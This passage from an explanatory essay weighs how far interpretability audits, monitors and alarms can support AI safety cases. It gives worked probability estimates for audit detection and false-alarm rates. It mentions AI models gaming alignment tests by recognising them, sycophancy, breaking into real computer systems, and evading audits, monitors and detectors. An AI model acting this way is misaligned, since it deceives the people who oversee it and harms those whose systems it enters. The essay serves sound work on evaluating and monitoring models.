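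He would still use interpretability alongside other methods, because it may fail in different cases than they do. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal audit each miss 20% of misaligned models. If their misses are unrelated, 4% will get past both. If the audit misses half of the models that the behavioural test missed, 10% will get past both, and if they miss the same models, the audit adds nothing. A developer can estimate the overlap by running both on the same planted faults.

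Nanda made an exception for research done by large numbers of highly capable AI systems, which he didn't feel able to predict. That exception matters more now than it did in 2025, because AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Agents could examine far more of a model than people could, but they would still have to show that they hadn't missed anything.

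### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that large networks contain mechanisms people could grasp. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a vastly simpler model could probably do the same. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to miss the edge cases, where the risks often are.

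This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one property. No paragraph could list the products of all pairs of 100-digit numbers, but you can tell whether a given product is even by looking at the last digit of each number. The property "never helps anyone grow a dangerous pathogen" may not have such a shortcut, but the complexity of a whole model doesn't show that every property lacks one. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in a person's memory if a computer can check it.

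Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values, so the maps can't have depended much on what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished in another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does one task. The parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

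They concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh at the time and is now out of date, since Anthropic has used a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to show that a clean result on its alignment tests was misleading. But Anthropic did not need to identify a circuit to do this, so the result also supports their alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This approach involves studying and changing patterns of activity across many neurons, without trying to explain the neurons or circuits themselves.

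Representation engineering also has trouble with edge cases, because a direction calculated from the average difference between two sets of prompts leaves out the exceptions. A developer might find that the direction tracks dishonesty very well on 1,000 ordinary prompts and still know little about how well it tracks an unusual kind of dishonesty that none of them contained.

Potts (2025) is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. This is a good reason to expect progress. But a safety case needs something closer to a guarantee that a new drug has no rare side effects, and biologists still can't give that, even though they understand a great deal about cells.

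Potts cites cases where interpretability led to better models, in reply to critics who say it never improves anything. In 2013, researchers used a method for looking inside image networks to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in another type of language model. These cases answer the criticism, but using interpretability to make models more capable is different from showing that a model is safe.

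On safety, Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes without any formal analysis of circuits, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions given to the model. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on huge amounts of adversarial behavioural testing. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 broke down in much this way later that year, and the internal experiment was something like the interpretability success story that Potts had said was missing.

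Nanda, Hendrycks and Potts disagree about how much to spend on interpretability, but none of them would base a safety case on a mechanistic explanation alone.

### How much an audit should change the estimate

Evidence that is too weak to carry a safety case can still improve one of its numbers. In the coding agent's case, the company started with a 10% chance that the model was misaligned. Suppose it now runs an audit of the model's internals that catches 95% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models:

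- 100 are misaligned, of which the audit catches 95 and clears 5.
- 900 are sound, of which the audit flags 9 and clears 891.

Of the 896 models that the audit clears, 5 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6%. In general, if $\pi$ is the chance before the audit, $m$ is the share of misaligned models it misses and $f$ is the share of sound models it flags, then

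$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

Using 0.6% in the safety case would lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe from one in 2,000 to about one in 36,000. But the models that get past the audit may be the best at avoiding detection, and may also be more likely to get past the monitor.

If the company measured the 95% only on planted faults, the rate for natural ones could be quite different. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the share of natural faults that the audit catches:

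| Natural faults caught | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 10% |

In the last row, the audit flags misaligned and sound models equally often, so its result gives no evidence about whether a model is misaligned. Suppose the company thinks the true detection rate is equally likely to be 95% or 20%. It should then use the average, 57.5%, which leaves a 4.6% chance of misalignment. That is about eight times the figure it would report if it used 95%.

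Even the rate for planted faults may be uncertain. If the 95% detection rate comes from finding 19 of 20 faults, the true rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), which would leave a chance of about 2.4% that a model that passed the audit is misaligned. To get that chance below one in 1,000, the company would need an audit that missed fewer than 0.9% of misaligned models. By the $3/n$ rule, it would have to plant about 340 faults and find every one. Those faults would also have to be a fair sample of the ones that could occur naturally, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

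Developers can reduce this problem by hiding some types of fault from the people who build the audit. Suppose those people develop it on nine types, and it catches 95% of those faults but only 60% of the faults of a tenth, hidden type. Then 60% is the better estimate of how often it would catch a type of fault that nobody has seen. This may not be enough, because the hidden faults are still planted. Developers could also test their audits on the few natural faults that they have discovered by other means, such as the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems.

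### The evidence each claim needs

To show that **a mechanism exists**, a developer needs an intervention that produces a specific predicted change, as when activating California features made Claude answer "Sacramento". The developer should also state the assumptions behind the causal conclusion, such as that the intervention didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and test the ones most likely to fail. The developer doesn't have to explain the rest of the model, because the claim is only that this mechanism exists.

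A claim about **an average effect** also needs a definite set of prompts and a margin of error. Predictions on new inputs matter more here, because the developer may have unintentionally fitted its explanation to the prompts it used. Suppose a developer reports that strengthening a refusal feature stops 95% of jailbreaks. After the developer has finalized its method, another team writes 200 new jailbreaks, and strengthening the feature stops 150 of them. The developer should then claim about 75%, plus or minus six percentage points, and only for jailbreaks like the new ones. It should also publish the 50 failures, because an attacker would start with those.

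The most direct evidence that **a behaviour occurs below some rate** still comes from running the whole model on realistic inputs, which includes the effects of its unexplained parts. Interpretability can help the developer find out whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, and it can provide an alarm for use after release. A safety case that relies on the alarm needs its false alarm rate and its miss rate, with the latter measured on people and models that are trying to evade it. With ten million conversations a day, flagging 1% of harmless ones would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. A team that can read only 1,000 flagged conversations a day would miss most real cases even if the alarm caught them all.

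A **universal claim** needs a limit on what the unexplained part of the model can do on any input in the stated domain. None of this evidence provides that limit, including the discovery of all 340 planted faults and a faithfulness of 99.9%. The developer could prove a bound, as Gross and colleagues did for their tiny transformers, or remove the unexplained part, as Nanda's commenter proposed. The developer could also make a narrower claim about the whole system and enforce it outside the model, for example with a program that blocks any payment that lacks an approval code.

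All four claims are more convincing if someone independent has checked them. Rerunning the developer's code on the same weights will catch a mistake in the calculation but repeat any poor choice of prompts or ablation method. A better check is for another team to start from the claim and design its own experiment. The guidelines that Bu describes could provide part of this check. They have another team member write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to respond. But a colleague may not be independent enough. Cotra argues that publishing the underlying evidence would let outside scientists judge it for themselves, and would also show whether the evaluators had done a good job. Access to the weights is a harder problem, because companies rarely share them and nobody can repeat a patching experiment without them.

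Evidence about a model's internals also goes out of date when the model changes. A proof applies to particular weights, so the developer has to run it again after further training. An alarm can stop working without any visible sign. Suppose it fires on 40 conversations a week before a round of training and on none afterwards. The training may have stopped the behaviour, or the model may now represent the same intention along a different direction. To find out, the developer can plant known faults in copies of the new model and check whether the alarm still catches them. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector too. For a training run that lasts months, the developer would have to repeat these checks at intervals and decide in advance which results would stop the run.
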